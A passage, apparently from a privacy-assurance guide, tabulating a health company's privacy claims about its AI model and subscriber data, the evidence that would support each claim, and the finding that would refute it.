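| Our staff don't look at profiles | Complete access records that the company can't alter and an outsider reads | One unexplained access, or staff access that nobody recorded |
| Our model's weights contain no profiles | An outside check of the training data that finds no profiles or conversations | A subscriber's private details recovered from the model |
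| The assistant doesn't give one subscriber's details to another | Many realistic trials on the current version, with the number of failures and the method of judging | One confirmed disclosure |
| We cannot read a profile while the model uses it | Phones that refuse unapproved software, and an independent review of the approved version and everything it loads | An approved version with a remote login, or an unmeasured file that can change what the software does |
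| We cannot read stored profiles | A design in which only the subscriber's device or a reviewed enclave can obtain the key | A support desk that restores old profiles for someone who has lost every device and password |
| We keep nothing else | A review of every log, alert and crash report, on the phone as well as the servers | Readable text from a conversation in any of them |
| We cannot single out one subscriber | An outside relay, and keys that the company can't vary from one person to another | Records that let the company match a request to an account |
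| We cannot tamper with the machines | Outside inspection of the hardware, and proof of where each machine is | A phone that accepts a key stolen from another chip |
| All of this is still true today | A public record of every version, builds that outsiders have reproduced, and reviews of later changes | A phone that accepts a version missing from the record |

For some of these claims, the health company may have no evidence of either kind. For instance, it might have a pre-launch audit of its enclave software but no outside evidence about its training data or account recovery. Its claims about those two would then be untested, and the company should leave them out of any statement that "independent auditors have verified our privacy".
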